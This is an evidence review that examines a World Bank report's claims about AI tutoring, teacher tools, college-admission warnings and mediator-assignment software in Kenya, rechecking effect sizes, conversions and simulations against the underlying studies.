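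The World Bank team calls this danger cognitive off-loading in Spotlight 3, a short chapter on the loss of skills. Pupils remember more when practice is hard enough to make them search their memory or try several approaches. Psychologists call this "desirable difficulty". A pupil who asks a chatbot for the answer skips this effort, and the teacher may not notice because the homework still looks good.

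Most of the evidence in Spotlight 3 comes from small, short experiments in high-income countries. An analysis of many ChatGPT studies found that people who used it made less mental effort and produced better work. In another experiment, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less brain activity, but the more drastic conclusions about long-term decline are based on only 18 participants.

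The most worrying results come from a 2026 study by David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhu Wu of Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12. According to the World Bank team, pupils' homework scores rose by 18 per cent over the six months after they first used AI, while their grades in monthly classroom exams fell by 20 per cent. Exam grades fell less among pupils who spent as long on homework as before. Pupils who had ever used AI later scored 5 to 7 per cent lower in entrance exams for senior high school and college.

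These pupils decided for themselves whether to use AI, so AI may not explain the whole drop. Losing interest in school, for example, could lead a pupil both to start using AI for homework and to do worse in exams. The World Bank team writes that the effect was strongest among pupils who used AI by October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so either the date is wrong or those pupils used some other software. Pupils who started later did not have such large losses, and the early users partly recovered, perhaps because they or their teachers learned to use AI better.

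In two studies from 2026, students got higher exam scores after researchers showed them how to use AI as a tutor instead of a source of answers. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a similar contrast between two American studies. In one, AI-powered mathematics practice may have helped struggling middle-school pupils, while in the other an AI assistant lowered college students' grades.

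A ministry can require safeguards in the tutor it buys, but not in the free chatbot on a pupil's own phone. The World Bank team sees the slower spread of AI in poorer countries as an opportunity, because it gives them time to learn from others. They could use that time to move some assessment from homework to the classroom before most pupils have a chatbot at home.

### Where the average of 0.12 comes from

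The WDR's figure for the average effect of AI tutoring, 0.12 standard deviations, comes from *Can EdTech Close Learning Gaps?* (2026), which Alegría Burneo, Lelys Dinarte-Diaz, Carolina Lopez and Ezequiel Molina wrote as a World Bank background paper. It combines 17 estimates from six studies. The World Bank team publishes all 17, from which the last column follows:

| Programme | Country | Estimates | Range | Simple average |
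|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rori | Ghana | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| After-school chatbot | Nigeria | 2 | 0.21 to 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Vocabulary and reading tutor | United States | 4 | −0.01 to 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Saga Education | United States | 6 | 0.04 to 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Reading chatbot | China | 2 | −0.06 to 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Two mathematics chatbots | Türkiye | 2 | −0.09 to −0.05 | −0.07 |

Ten of the 17 estimates come from the United States and none from a low-income country. Eight lie within 0.1 of zero, and four of those are negative.

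Saga Education, which supplies six of the 17 estimates, alternates tutoring by a person with work on a computer. Its pupils took part in the school years 2018/19 and 2019/20, well before ChatGPT. A government cannot infer from their progress what software would achieve without the human tutors, who are the expensive part. Including Saga slightly lowers the simple average of the estimates, from 0.14 to 0.13.

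More seriously, the programmes differ too much for their average to describe any of them. Only the trials in Nigeria and Türkiye clearly tested a modern chatbot as the main tool. Their four estimates average just under 0.1, which combines gains in Nigeria with losses in Türkiye. The outcomes measured also differ. In both reading programmes, pupils gained most on a measure of word knowledge and little or nothing on comprehension.

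The Turkish entry for the ordinary chatbot also looks too small. A loss of 17 per cent of the average mark can equal 0.09 standard deviations only if the standard deviation is nearly twice the average mark (0.17 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 1.9). On an ordinary test, most pupils would then have scored close to zero. Burneo and colleagues may have used a different measure, but if they didn't, their figure understates the harm.

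In the box that presents the average, the World Bank team calls the evidence "still evolving", refers to a "small set of pilot studies" and warns that published results may overstate the typical effect. This caution is appropriate, but it is hard to reconcile with the "strong support for adoption at scale" that the team claims for tutoring elsewhere in the chapter.

The team also concludes that AI tutoring works best alongside teachers. The Nigerian trial fits this conclusion, but pupils in Ghana worked on their own and the effect there was larger. The conclusion may still be right, especially for general-purpose chatbots, which pupils can misuse more easily than a scripted course.

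Any average from early 2026 will soon be out of date. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence on AI in schools. They concluded that AI helps pupils while they have it, but that results are mixed once pupils work alone. The AI Hub for Education's update, *A November 2026 Review*, counts 52 papers.

### Trials in Sierra Leone and the Dominican Republic

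Burneo and colleagues' average leaves out a trial from Sierra Leone, a low-income country. Google and its partner Fab AI reported the trial in May 2026, in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). They enrolled 1,763 junior secondary pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms. Half the classrooms, chosen at random, used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, while the others continued with standard instruction (*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 2026).

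The effect was 0.258 standard deviations (p = 0.029). This is more convincing evidence for a chatbot than the Nigerian result in one respect, because pupils used the chatbot during existing lessons instead of getting additional ones. The estimate is still imprecise, since the p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.49, which includes both a trivial effect and a very large one. According to the AEA RCT Registry, 1,423 of the pupils belonged to the balanced panel, the group the researchers could compare over time.

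*DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (The Context, 2026) reports that the strongest pupils gained the most. If so, the chatbot did the least for weaker pupils who can't follow the lesson, the ones tutoring is supposed to help. The chatbot's maker also helped run the trial. The equipment was more demanding than Rori's. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) includes a photograph of a class at desktop computers, but most rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa have no consistent internet access.

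In *Improving Student Outcomes through Adaptive Learning Platforms*, Lopez and Pineda (2026) tested adaptive software, which adjusts exercises to each pupil's level. The trial covered 1,333 ninth-grade pupils in 38 classrooms in the Dominican Republic. The software replaced two of the seven weekly hours of mathematics and raised test scores by 0.29 to 0.31 standard deviations in six months. Carolina Lopez also worked on the WDR's average.

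Some classrooms also had small-group tutoring. Lopez and Pineda found that pupils in these classrooms used the software less, and that the combined benefit was less than the sum of the two programmes' separate benefits. This tests the combination of human tutors and software more directly than the comparison between Ghana and Nigeria does, and it suggests that a ministry should check that adding the second programme improves on the first alone before paying for both.

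The effect in the Dominican Republic was as large as the chatbots' effects in Nigeria and Sierra Leone. The trials used different tests and lasted different lengths of time, so they don't establish which kind of software is better. But a school that already has computers may not need a generative tutor to get a good result.

### How test scores become years of schooling

To turn 0.12 standard deviations into 0.56 years of schooling, the World Bank team used a rate from a 2019 paper by David Evans and Fei Yuan, who looked at how literacy rises with years of schooling in a sample of low- and middle-income countries. One standard deviation of literacy corresponded to between 4.7 and 6.8 years of school, depending on the method. The World Bank team uses the lower figure:

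0.12 × 4.7 = 0.56 years

The same rate gives very different results from some of the claims for individual programmes:

| Result | Effect size | Years of schooling at 4.7 per standard deviation | Published claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 estimates | 0.12 | 0.56 | At least 0.56 years |
| Nigeria, English only | 0.23 | 1.1 | None |
| Sierra Leone | 0.258 | 1.2 | 1.2 to 1.7 years |
| Nigeria, whole test | 0.31 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 2 years |
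| Rori | 0.36 | 1.7 | "Nearly one full year" |

The claim about Rori in the Overview is the World Bank team's own. Spotlight 1 describes Rori's effect as "approximately the equivalent of one year". Neither is consistent with the rate in chapter 5, which would make Rori worth about 1.7 years.

The lower figure for Rori probably comes from Henkel and colleagues, who compared the two groups directly. The Rori group's extra gain (3.01 questions) was 1.4 times what the comparison group learned in just under seven months (2.12 questions). That equals nine to ten months of ordinary lessons, or about a school year. If 0.36 standard deviations is a year of learning, then 0.12 is a third of a year, not more than half.

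Their method is better for Ghana because it uses pupils at similar schools who took the same test. By the rate in chapter 5, the comparison group's progress of about 0.26 standard deviations would be worth 1.2 years of schooling, even though those pupils made it in under seven months without AI. Some of that progress may come from taking the same test twice, but the result still shows that a general rate can fit a particular school poorly.

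The conversion has other weaknesses. Evans and Yuan studied literacy, and mathematics or digital skills may not grow at the same pace. People who stay at school longer may also have been better readers to begin with, in which case schooling explains only part of their advantage.

An effect size also depends on how much pupils' scores vary within a study. If pupils in two programmes each gain three questions on a test, the effect is 0.3 where the standard deviation is 10 questions and 0.6 where it is 5. When effects are converted into years of schooling, the second programme would seem to provide twice as many, although its pupils learned the same amount.

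Measuring gains in years of learning also makes them look larger where schools are worse. If pupils in one country learn half as much in a year as pupils in another, the same effect size equals twice as many years of learning there. A claim of "two years of learning in six weeks" may therefore reflect the quality of ordinary lessons as much as the effect of the chatbot. It doesn't mean that Nigerian pupils covered two years of the English curriculum in 12 sessions.

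For budgeting, the cost of a given improvement is more useful than a number of years. At $5 per pupil, Rori costs about $1.40 for each tenth of a standard deviation if the Ghanaian result holds. If the effect were 0.12 standard deviations, the cost would be about $4.20, which could still be good value compared with other uses of the money. A ministry could find out which figure is closer by giving Rori to a random half of 100 schools and the same hour of practice on paper to the rest, then testing all the pupils without their phones.

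## AI help for teachers and college applicants

An AI tutor teaches pupils directly, so researchers can judge it by how much the pupils learn. A lesson planner or essay marker saves the teacher time or helps the teacher make better decisions, and pupils benefit only if the teacher uses that time or help well. Such a tool can therefore work as its makers promise without changing test scores.

In chapter 5, the World Bank team argues that AI's promise in education is to free teachers to explain difficult ideas, motivate pupils and respond to their needs. The team adds that this shift can make "a meaningful difference" even in low-resource settings, citing a 2019 paper by Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian. The paper reports a trial in which pupils in India practised with adaptive software at after-school centres. The trial is good evidence for tutoring, but the researchers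 did not test what happens when software frees a teacher's time.

School principals in Africa, Asia and Latin America report spending 30 to 35 per cent of their time on administration and budgets, or 12 to 14 hours of a 40-hour week. As a remedy, the team gives the example of El Director LIBRE, an AI assistant for Latin American principals that the World Bank described in a 2025 publication. The team also does not report in Chapter 5 how many hours the assistant saves or what principals do with that time.

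### Teachers' questions in Sierra Leone

TheTeacher.AI is a chatbot that teachers in Sierra Leone reach through WhatsApp. Before each question goes to a language model, software adds instructions, such as not to assume that the class has digital equipment. In *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?*, Choi, Garrod and colleagues (2023) tested these instructions by asking 40 times for a lesson plan on climate change. Without the instructions, 16 of the 40 answers relied on digital whiteboards, PowerPoint or online resources. With them, two answers mentioned online resources and none mentioned digital whiteboards or PowerPoint.

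Getting teachers to use the chatbot was harder. In April 2023 the developers showed it to 1,000 primary school teachers at a government workshop. About half had WhatsApp numbers, many had no data or an uncharged phone, and by July 131 of them had tried it. Those who did often began with broad questions, such as "how can I teach maths?", and needed practice in narrowing them. By July, 193 teachers, including staff from a non-profit school network, had sent 6,900 questions. Choi and colleagues estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of the people who tried the chatbot found it valuable enough to use often.

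A larger study, *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025), analysed 40,350 questions that 469 teachers and principals asked a chatbot over 17 months. About 69 per cent of the conversations were requests for facts or explanations of concepts, and 11 per cent concerned lesson planning and assessment. The median user sent about three questions a month. Excluding people who never used the chatbot after the day of their training, about 70 per cent of users were active in the first month and about 25 per cent in the seventeenth.

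The researchers also entered a sample of the questions into Google, using settings that imitated a cheap phone in Sierra Leone:

| | Chatbot answer | Web search result |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 156 words | 3,311 words |
| Data needed to load it | 0.8 kilobytes | 2,499 kilobytes |
| Cost of data and computing per 1,000 | $0.30 (2024) | $2.41 |
| Share that raters thought contained inaccurate information | 10% | 31% |

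Raters who did not know which answers came from AI also scored the chatbot's answers 1.23 points higher for relevance than search results on a five-point scale. But each search result they saw was one page picked at random from the top five, whereas a teacher can skip a bad page. This probably makes search look less accurate than it is in practice. It also makes search look cheaper, because a teacher who opens several pages uses more data.

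Almost all of the $0.30 is the fee for using the model, which the project pays, so an answer costs the teacher almost nothing. At the average of 8.4 questions a month, the fee is about 3 cents per teacher a year. The workshops needed to get teachers started probably cost far more.

Sierra Leonean teachers surveyed at the non-profit network's schools gave several reasons for choosing the chatbot over web search: 85 per cent said it gave a useful answer right away, 72 per cent found it more trustworthy, and 65 per cent said it worked better with their internet connection. The World Bank team writes that teachers in Sierra Leone preferred the chatbot because they considered it more accurate and relevant than web searches. That conclusion is reasonable given the survey, but it merges two groups of teachers, because the ratings for accuracy and relevance came from 25 teachers whom the researchers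 recruited online from around the world.

Neither study measured how well teachers taught or how much their pupils learned. A typical user asked three questions a month, which is unlikely to change their lessons much. Any large benefit would have to come from the small group of heavy users, the top tenth of whom sent at least 21 questions a month.

### Time saved on lesson plans

The clearest measurement of time saved comes from a randomised trial of 259 teachers at 68 secondary schools in England, described in the Education Endowment Foundation's *Could using ChatGPT and guide cut teachers’ planning time?* Half the schools got ChatGPT and a guide to using it, while teachers at the others agreed to avoid generative AI when planning. The Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* reports that teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week on planning, 31 per cent less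 than the 81.5 minutes spent by those without it. Experts who reviewed the materials without knowing how teachers had made them saw no loss of quality.

Saving 25 minutes a week is welcome, but it would not transform a crowded school. In a class of 40, that is 38 seconds per pupil. A teacher could do more with the time by planning one better explanation for the whole class, or could go home earlier, which might help keep teachers in the profession.

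English teachers also have computers, reliable internet access and a model that works best in their own language. In the Indian state of Karnataka, Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues (2025), in *Shiksha Copilot*, studied a planner for government schools that teach in English or Kannada. It works as follows:

1. A language model drafts a lesson plan in the five-part format that the state requires, using passages retrieved from the state's textbooks.
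2. A human curator corrects the draft.
3. The teacher adapts the plan to the class.

The 1,043 teachers spent less time on planning than before and reported less stress. There was no control group, so other changes during the school year may explain part of the drop. The Kannada plans needed extensive editing, even though the developers had fine-tuned a model for Indian languages to translate them. Charitable grants paid for the curators, the software and the model's fees. A state that took over the planner would have to budget for all three.

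Some of the time teachers saved had gone into writing documents that administrators require. A state could save that time more cheaply by asking for fewer documents. Dennison and colleagues also found that many teachers moved towards more classroom activities, but staff shortages and other administrative duties limited how far they could change their lessons.

Two newer trials address questions that these studies leave open. In autumn 2025, researchers in England randomly assigned primary teachers to use or avoid Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, while letting both groups use other AI tools. This design, described in the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, can show whether a specialised planner is better than a general chatbot. A trial in Bogotá is of a kind more useful to a ministry of education in a developing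 country. In *Complementing Teachers*, Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales (2026) randomised low-income public secondary schools to test a planner meant to help mathematics teachers teach pupils of different levels in the same class. They examine pupils' learning as well as teachers' work.

### Marking practice essays in Brazil

The best evidence that AI help for teachers can raise pupils' scores comes from the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. In 2019, pupils in their last year of school practised for the essay in Brazil's national university entrance exam on a platform from the company Letrus. Ferman, Lima and Riva (2020), in *Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom*, randomly assigned 178 public schools with about 19,000 pupils to three groups. One version of the platform gave instant comments on spelling and style, followed about three days later by a mark and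 comments from a person. The other used AI alone, with an instant score and standard comments from a database. The figures below come from J-PAL's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil*:

| | AI and human markers | AI alone | No platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | 55 | 55 | 68 |
| Practice essays per pupil | 6.3 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| Effect on essay scores, in standard deviations | About 0.09 | About 0.09 | – |
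| Teachers who felt their time was very insufficient | 9% | About the same as with no platform | 23% |

The state gave laptops to schools in all three groups, so the laptops cannot explain the difference. The gain is a modest 17 points out of 1,000, or about 9 per cent of the gap between public and private schools. Pupils with the platform also wrote about 30 per cent more practice essays, which may account for some of the gain. This hardly matters for a school system, because faster marking makes more practice possible.

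Human markers did not raise scores any further, although pupils were more likely to find the comments very useful. In both groups with the platform, pupils discussed about 35 per cent more essays individually with their teachers, but only teachers who also had human markers felt less short of time. The AI alone seems to have changed what teachers did without reducing their workload, though Ferman and colleagues warn that differences in who answered the teacher survey could explain this contrast.

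The World Bank team fairly summarises the trial as finding that teachers spent more time discussing essays and pupils did better in the exam. But the main estimate combines the official exam with a similar essay that the researchers arranged. Ferman and colleagues also found no significant effect on narrative writing, other language skills or unrelated subjects such as mathematics. The extra essay practice doesn't seem to have harmed learning in these subjects, since they could rule out even small negative effects.

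The Letrus system used in the 2019 trial was predictive AI, although the team presents the trial under a heading about large language models. The system measured features of the text, predicted a score and selected comments that people had already written. The most convincing result in that part of chapter 5 is therefore not evidence for generative AI. A current language model could comment on an argument in much more detail, but adding human markers who did this in the trial did not raise scores further.

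Espírito Santo later adopted the version without human markers across the state. According to J-PAL's *Artificial intelligence to strengthen high school students' writing skills*, more than 100,000 pupils have enrolled since 2020. In the trial, 75 to 80 per cent of pupils submitted each essay, but the statewide average was 50 per cent in 2022 and 60 per cent in 2023. If the benefit is proportional to participation, the average effect in 2023 would have been about 0.07 standard deviations.

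A different group of Brazilian researchers then developed a marking tool for schools without enough computers, described in *Towards bridging the digital divide in Brazil* (Matos, 2023). Pupils write on paper, and the teacher photographs the essays with a phone app. Linked computers elsewhere mark each essay in three to five minutes and return the result to the app. Pupils get their comments on paper, and the teacher gets a summary for the class.

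The World Bank team describes the tool as small AI that needs no extra infrastructure or reliable internet access. That is true in the classroom, which needs only one phone and an occasional connection, but the marking still depends on a computing centre. Isotani (2024), one of the developers, reports that the tool has reached more than 500,000 pupils and 20,000 teachers in over 7,000 schools. Those numbers show that schools can use it, but not that pupils write better as a result. The Letrus trial can't show that either, because the paper tool also has to read handwriting and could mistake an untidy word for a misspelt one.

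### Warnings for college applicants in Chile

Applicants to Chile's more selective universities rank up to ten degree programmes on a central website. An algorithm then gives each applicant a place in the programme they ranked highest among those for which their score is good enough. Applicants who overestimate their chances and list only programmes that require higher scores than theirs get no place.

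The World Bank team writes that ConsiliumBots, an organisation that gives applicants personalised advice, has "helped 44 percent more students go to college". The figure comes from *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale* (Larroucau, Rios and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted with Chile's education ministry during the 2022 admissions round. The ministry emailed 107,663 early applicants a link to a personal web page, and 28.5 per cent of them opened it. Some pages, chosen at random, contained only general information. Others added past cut-off scores, and a third kind also had warnings, such as a red alert beside any programme where the applicant's chance of admission was below 1 per cent. Applicants could then change their lists.

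| Result among applicants who opened the page | No information on chances | Cut-off scores and warnings | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got a place, if their first list would have earned none | 2.8% | 4.0% | 44% |
| Got a programme higher on their list, if they already had a place | 3.3% | 3.9% | 20% |
| Gained in either way and stayed in the programme for two years | 2.1% | 2.8% | 34% |

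The 44 per cent increase is a rise from 2.8 to 4.0 per cent, or 1.2 extra places for every 100 applicants who would otherwise have had none. The analysis included 6,277 such applicants, so warning all of them would have produced about 77 more places. Nearly 23,400 other applicants already had a place, so the total number with a place would have risen by only about 0.3 per cent.

"Go to college" is also wrong, because the figure counts offers of a place. Some people who get an offer don't enrol, and some who don't get one attend a university outside the central system. The abstract of the paper's 2025 version, which the World Bank team cites, already limits the 44 per cent to "previously unmatched students".

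The 44 per cent result is also somewhat uncertain. After the researchers adjusted for testing several outcomes, its p-value was 0.099, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The finding on students who gained a place and stayed for two years is stronger (p = 0.0099) and more important, since a place does little for a student who soon drops out. Christopher Neilson, one of the four researchers, founded and runs ConsiliumBots, which has contracts with the ministry. The paper discloses this, and the outcomes come from official records, which leaves less room for bias.

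The web page in the trial estimated applicants' chances from their scores and past admissions, then displayed a suitable message. Applicants did not chat with it, although the World Bank team discusses the tool under a heading about AI assistants and chatbots. Explicit warnings clearly improved applicants' results. Showing only past cut-off scores led more applicants to change their lists but did not clearly improve their results. Once the system exists, warning another applicant costs almost nothing, so even a gain of 1.2 percentage points can be good value.

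Chile extended the advice to the whole country in 2023. Larroucau and colleagues evaluated it by using WhatsApp messages to encourage applicants to look at their pages. They estimate that the advice roughly doubled the chance of a place for applicants whose first list would not have earned them one. The gains carried over into enrolment. This is better support for the World Bank's claim than the 44 per cent, although applicants needed advice more than usual in 2023 because a new scoring scale had made earlier cut-offs useless.

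Chile also had room for more students. About 20 per cent of its 147,056 places were empty at the end of the process, and the applicants who benefited were spread over 910 programmes. Where every place fills, advice can still help people find programmes that suit them better, but each extra applicant who gets a place displaces another. The AEA RCT Registry's *Enabling Access to Free Higher Education in Bogotá through Personalized Admission Chances* describes a further test planned for 2026 and 2027. The trial randomly assigns individual applicants to see their chances on each programme's page, to see those chances and also get a risk report before submitting their list, or to apply as usual.

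## Assigning cases and reading documents in courts

The WDR's main example of AI in the courts is software that suggests mediators for cases in Kenya. It is the kind of predictive back-end tool that Gill recommends in the foreword.

The evidence for AI in courts is much thinner than in health and education, where researchers have tested eye screening on real patients in several countries and AI tutors on thousands of pupils. The 8 per cent gain that the World Bank team expects from the Kenyan software comes from a computer simulation, and a randomised test of the idea behind it found similar settlement rates in both groups. The team's summary of "evidence-backed" uses at the end of chapter 5 includes forecasting, enforcement and monitoring at the back end, but not courts.

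### Mediation in Kenya

The World Bank (2017) reported that civil cases in Kenya took an average of 24 months, largely because there were too few judges and magistrates. The 2010 constitution allowed the judiciary to promote alternatives to trials, and in April 2016 the judiciary introduced court-annexed mediation with the World Bank's support.

A mediator helps the two sides reach their own settlement and cannot impose one. The Global Legal Post's *Kenya* (2025) quotes the 2022 rules, which allow mediation in person or online and do not count a judge's attempts to settle a case during a trial as mediation. The court screens civil cases and refers suitable ones, many of them about land, inheritance or custody. The parties then have 70 days to agree. If they fail, the case goes back to court. Deeb reports in *Mediator Value Added and the Matching of Mediators to Court Cases* (2023) that this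 happens in 58 per cent of mediations.

For each new mediation case in Kenya, a court officer has to find a willing mediator accredited for that court and type of dispute. The country has more than 2,000 mediators, 87 court stations and about a dozen case types, and the judiciary prefers mediators to have no more than three cases at once. Officers used to find mediators by phone and keep records on paper and in Excel, but they now use a digital platform called Cadaster.

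Much of the improvement came from the platform itself. In *A Justice System's Leap from Records to Results*, a set of World Bank slides, Lu calls the platform Arbiter and reports that the share of cases with data problems fell from 73 to 2 per cent between 2021 and 2022. Delays in assigning and paying mediators fell by about 60 per cent. The new records also showed that some qualified mediators had many cases while others had none, and that officers had sent some cases to ineligible mediators. The platform now preselects the eligible ones, which requires a simple filter and no AI.

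### From the new case to the suggested mediator

Farabi, Marti Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *SMaRT*, describe the algorithm they designed to make Cadaster's suggestions. It works as follows:

1. The software finds the mediators who are accredited for the case's court and type.
2. It looks up an estimate, based on past cases, of how much each mediator raises or lowers the chance of a settlement.
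3. It generates some likely future cases from the rate at which each type of case has reached each court.
4. It works out how to share the new case and the likely ones among the mediators so as to get the most settlements, minus a penalty for overloading anyone.
5. It suggests the mediator who comes out best for the new case, typically within about a quarter of a second.
6. A court officer accepts or rejects the suggestion.
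7. When the case ends, the software updates its estimate of the mediator.

In step 4 the software maximises

expected settlements − λ × (the sum of each mediator's excess cases squared)

Excess cases are those above the limit of three. The penalty squares their number, so a mediator's third excess case adds more to it than the first. The judiciary can choose λ (lambda), and a higher value makes the limit stricter.

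A small example shows why the software has to look ahead. Suppose mediator A settles 60 per cent of cases, B 55 per cent and C 40 per cent, the same levels of skill that Farabi and colleagues use in a test of their own. A is accredited for family and land disputes, B only for family disputes and C only for land disputes. Nobody has any cases yet. Three family disputes arrive, followed by three land disputes:

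| Rule | Family disputes | Land disputes | Expected settlements | Cases over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the best mediator | A, A, A | A, A, A | 3.60 | 3 |
| Use the best mediator who has room | A, A, A | C, C, C | 3.00 | 0 |
| Give everyone two cases | A, B, B | A, C, C | 3.10 | 0 |
| Save A for the land disputes | B, B, B | A, A, A | 3.45 | 0 |

Assigning every case to mediator A produces the most settlements but gives A twice the preferred number of cases. Assigning each case to the best mediator who has room produces the fewest, because A's three places fill with family disputes, which B handles almost as well, and C gets all the land disputes. Saving A for the land disputes produces nearly as many settlements as overloading A, but it is possible only if the software predicts that land disputes will arrive.

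The choice between the first and last rows depends on λ. If λ is 0.1, the penalty for three excess cases is 0.1 × 3² = 0.9, much more than the gain of 0.15 settlements, so A is saved for the land disputes. If λ is 0.005, the penalty is only 0.045, so A gets every case.

Saving mediator A also means deliberately giving the families in the first three disputes a slightly weaker mediator to benefit people who haven't come to court yet. That is a reasonable way to run a public service, but the judiciary should be open about it.

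### Estimating how good a mediator is

A mediator's past settlement rate can mislead, because some disputes are easier to settle than others. Suppose an average mediator settles 60 per cent of family disputes and 30 per cent of land disputes, and two mediators have these (invented) records:

| | Mediator D | Mediator E |
|---|---|---|
| Family disputes | 16 | 4 |
| Land disputes | 4 | 16 |
| Settled | 10 of 20 (50%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
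| An average mediator would have settled | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| Difference, in percentage points | −4 | +9 |

D has the higher settlement rate but did slightly worse than an average mediator would have done with the same cases, while E did much better.

Farabi and colleagues adjust in this way for the type of case, the court, the period and how the case reached mediation. They borrowed the method from research on how much teachers contribute to test scores. They also move each estimate towards the average, because a mediator who has settled two cases out of two may just have been lucky. By a rough calculation from their figures, the estimate for a mediator with two past cases keeps about 14 per cent of the measured difference from the average, and the estimate for one with 20 cases keeps about 61 per cent. E's advantage would therefore count as about 5.5 points instead of 9.

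The adjustment can only account for what is in the records. If officers used to give the most bitter disputes to their best mediators, those mediators will look worse than they are. Assigning cases at random avoids this problem. Deeb registered a trial that would randomly assign at least 300 cases, half to mediators with above-average estimates and half to mediators with below-average ones. The main outcome was whether the parties reached an agreement.

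Lu reports that agreement rates were similar in the two groups, although the better-rated mediators closed cases 15 per cent faster. This casts serious doubt on the algorithm, because choosing mediators by their estimated effects won't produce more settlements if the estimates don't predict who settles more cases. Farabi and colleagues put the standard deviation of mediators' effects at 13.4 percentage points. If quality follows a bell curve and the estimates were perfect, the better half of mediators would have a settlement rate about 21 percentage points higher than the other half, a gap that even a small trial should have detected.

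Many of the estimates rest on only a few cases. With 300 cases, the margin of error would be about 11 points in either direction, so the trial could have missed a useful difference. Closing cases faster is also valuable because it frees mediators for other disputes, but the public registration does not list speed as an outcome.

### The simulation behind the 8 per cent

To compare rules for assigning cases, Farabi and colleagues built a simulation from the records of 30,633 cases between 2016 and 2025 and ran it 128 times for each rule. Each excess case a mediator has for a day counts as one overload day, and the table gives the yearly average per mediator. The Gini index measures inequality in caseloads, from 0 if all mediators have the same number of cases to nearly 100 if one mediator has them all.

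| Rule | Cases settled | Overload days | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least busy mediator | 46.7% | 0.10 | 26 |
| **If the software knows each mediator's true quality** | | | |
| Best mediator who has room | 56.9% | 0.32 | 75 |
| SMaRT, weak penalty (λ = 0.01) | 61.7% | 52.68 | 87 |
| SMaRT, strong penalty (λ = 0.5) | 57.4% | 0.94 | 75 |
| **If it estimates quality from past cases** | | | |
| Best mediator who has room | 47.3% | 0.38 | 63 |
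| The same, with some exploration | 48.9% | 0.31 | 51 |
| SMaRT with exploration, weak penalty | 49.5% | 9.31 | 52 |
| SMaRT with exploration, strong penalty | 48.9% | 0.29 | 47 |

The World Bank team's "up to 8 percent" is the relative increase from 56.9 to 61.7 per cent, a gain of 4.8 percentage points. That gain required exact information about every mediator's ability, which no court has. The software also raised the average overload from a third of a day a year to nearly 53 days and made caseloads more unequal. When overload was penalized strongly enough to keep it below one day, the gain was half a percentage point.

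The lower half of the table is closer to what the judiciary can expect. Exploration means sometimes assigning cases to mediators whose quality is uncertain. The software draws a random value from the range of plausible estimates of each mediator's quality and treats that value as correct. New mediators have wide ranges, so they sometimes get the highest value and a chance to show how good they are. Under this simple rule, 48.9 per cent of cases settled. Under SMaRT, the share was 49.5 per cent at best, and no higher than under the simple rule when the penalty was strong.

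SMaRT looks better when compared with the old manual system. Farabi and colleagues report that officers choosing mediators by hand did barely better than if they had assigned cases in turn. The nearest equivalent in the simulation is assigning each case to the least busy mediator, which settled 46.7 per cent of cases. SMaRT's 49.5 per cent is 6 per cent higher in relative terms, so the 8 per cent is not unreasonable as an upper limit. But most of the improvement would come from the simple rule with exploration, which a competent programmer could add to the platform.

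All these figures depend on the assumption that each mediator has a stable effect on the chance of a settlement. The simulation uses this assumption to generate its outcomes, so it can't test it. Deeb's trial used real cases and didn't find the expected difference.

### Four claims in the WDR

The World Bank team describes the Kenyan software more cautiously in chapter 5 than in the Overview:

| Claim | Where | Evidence |
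|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is "expected" to raise resolution rates by up to 8 per cent | Chapter 5 | Simulated, under ideal conditions |
| It "increased the chances of successful mediation" | Overview | No observed increase in the simulation paper or the randomised test |
| Finding a mediator took up to 10 days and now mostly takes one | Chapter 5 | Plausible, but delays had already fallen before the algorithm |
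| AI is "helping reduce a large backlog of cases" | Overview | Farabi and colleagues did not measure the backlog |

The Overview presents a forecast as a result when it says that SMaRT has assigned more than 10,000 cases "each year". Farabi and colleagues describe the algorithm as "queued" to become the engine behind Cadaster's suggestions and say that a year-long randomised trial has been approved. The World Bank team calls it "newly deployed" in chapter 5, which may well have been true by August 2026, but software that was new in 2026 cannot have assigned cases each year. The figure probably covers all the cases that pass through Cadaster.

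The claim about assignment times compares the slowest cases before the change with typical cases now. The improvement is probably still real, and it matters to people who have 70 days to reach a settlement. The platform seems to account for most of it, since the 60 per cent reduction in delays that Lu reports came with digitisation. The AEA RCT Registry describes a planned three-month pilot in which only some court stations would have Cadaster. Comparing those stations with the others would be a good way to measure the platform's effect without the algorithm.

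A rough calculation suggests that the algorithm could do little to reduce the backlog. If 42 per cent of 10,000 mediations a year succeed, 4,200 disputes end without a trial. Raising the success rate by 0.6 percentage points, the realistic gain over the simple rule, would add 60, and raising it by the full 4.8 points would add only 480. A country without mediation would gain far more from introducing it than from choosing mediators by algorithm.

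The Overview also says that the algorithm made assignments fairer. Caseloads may well be more even than before, as chapter 5 reports, but in the simulation, assigning each case to the least busy mediator was by far the fairest rule. The judiciary cannot have both nearly equal caseloads and the highest settlement rate, so it has to choose a balance between them.

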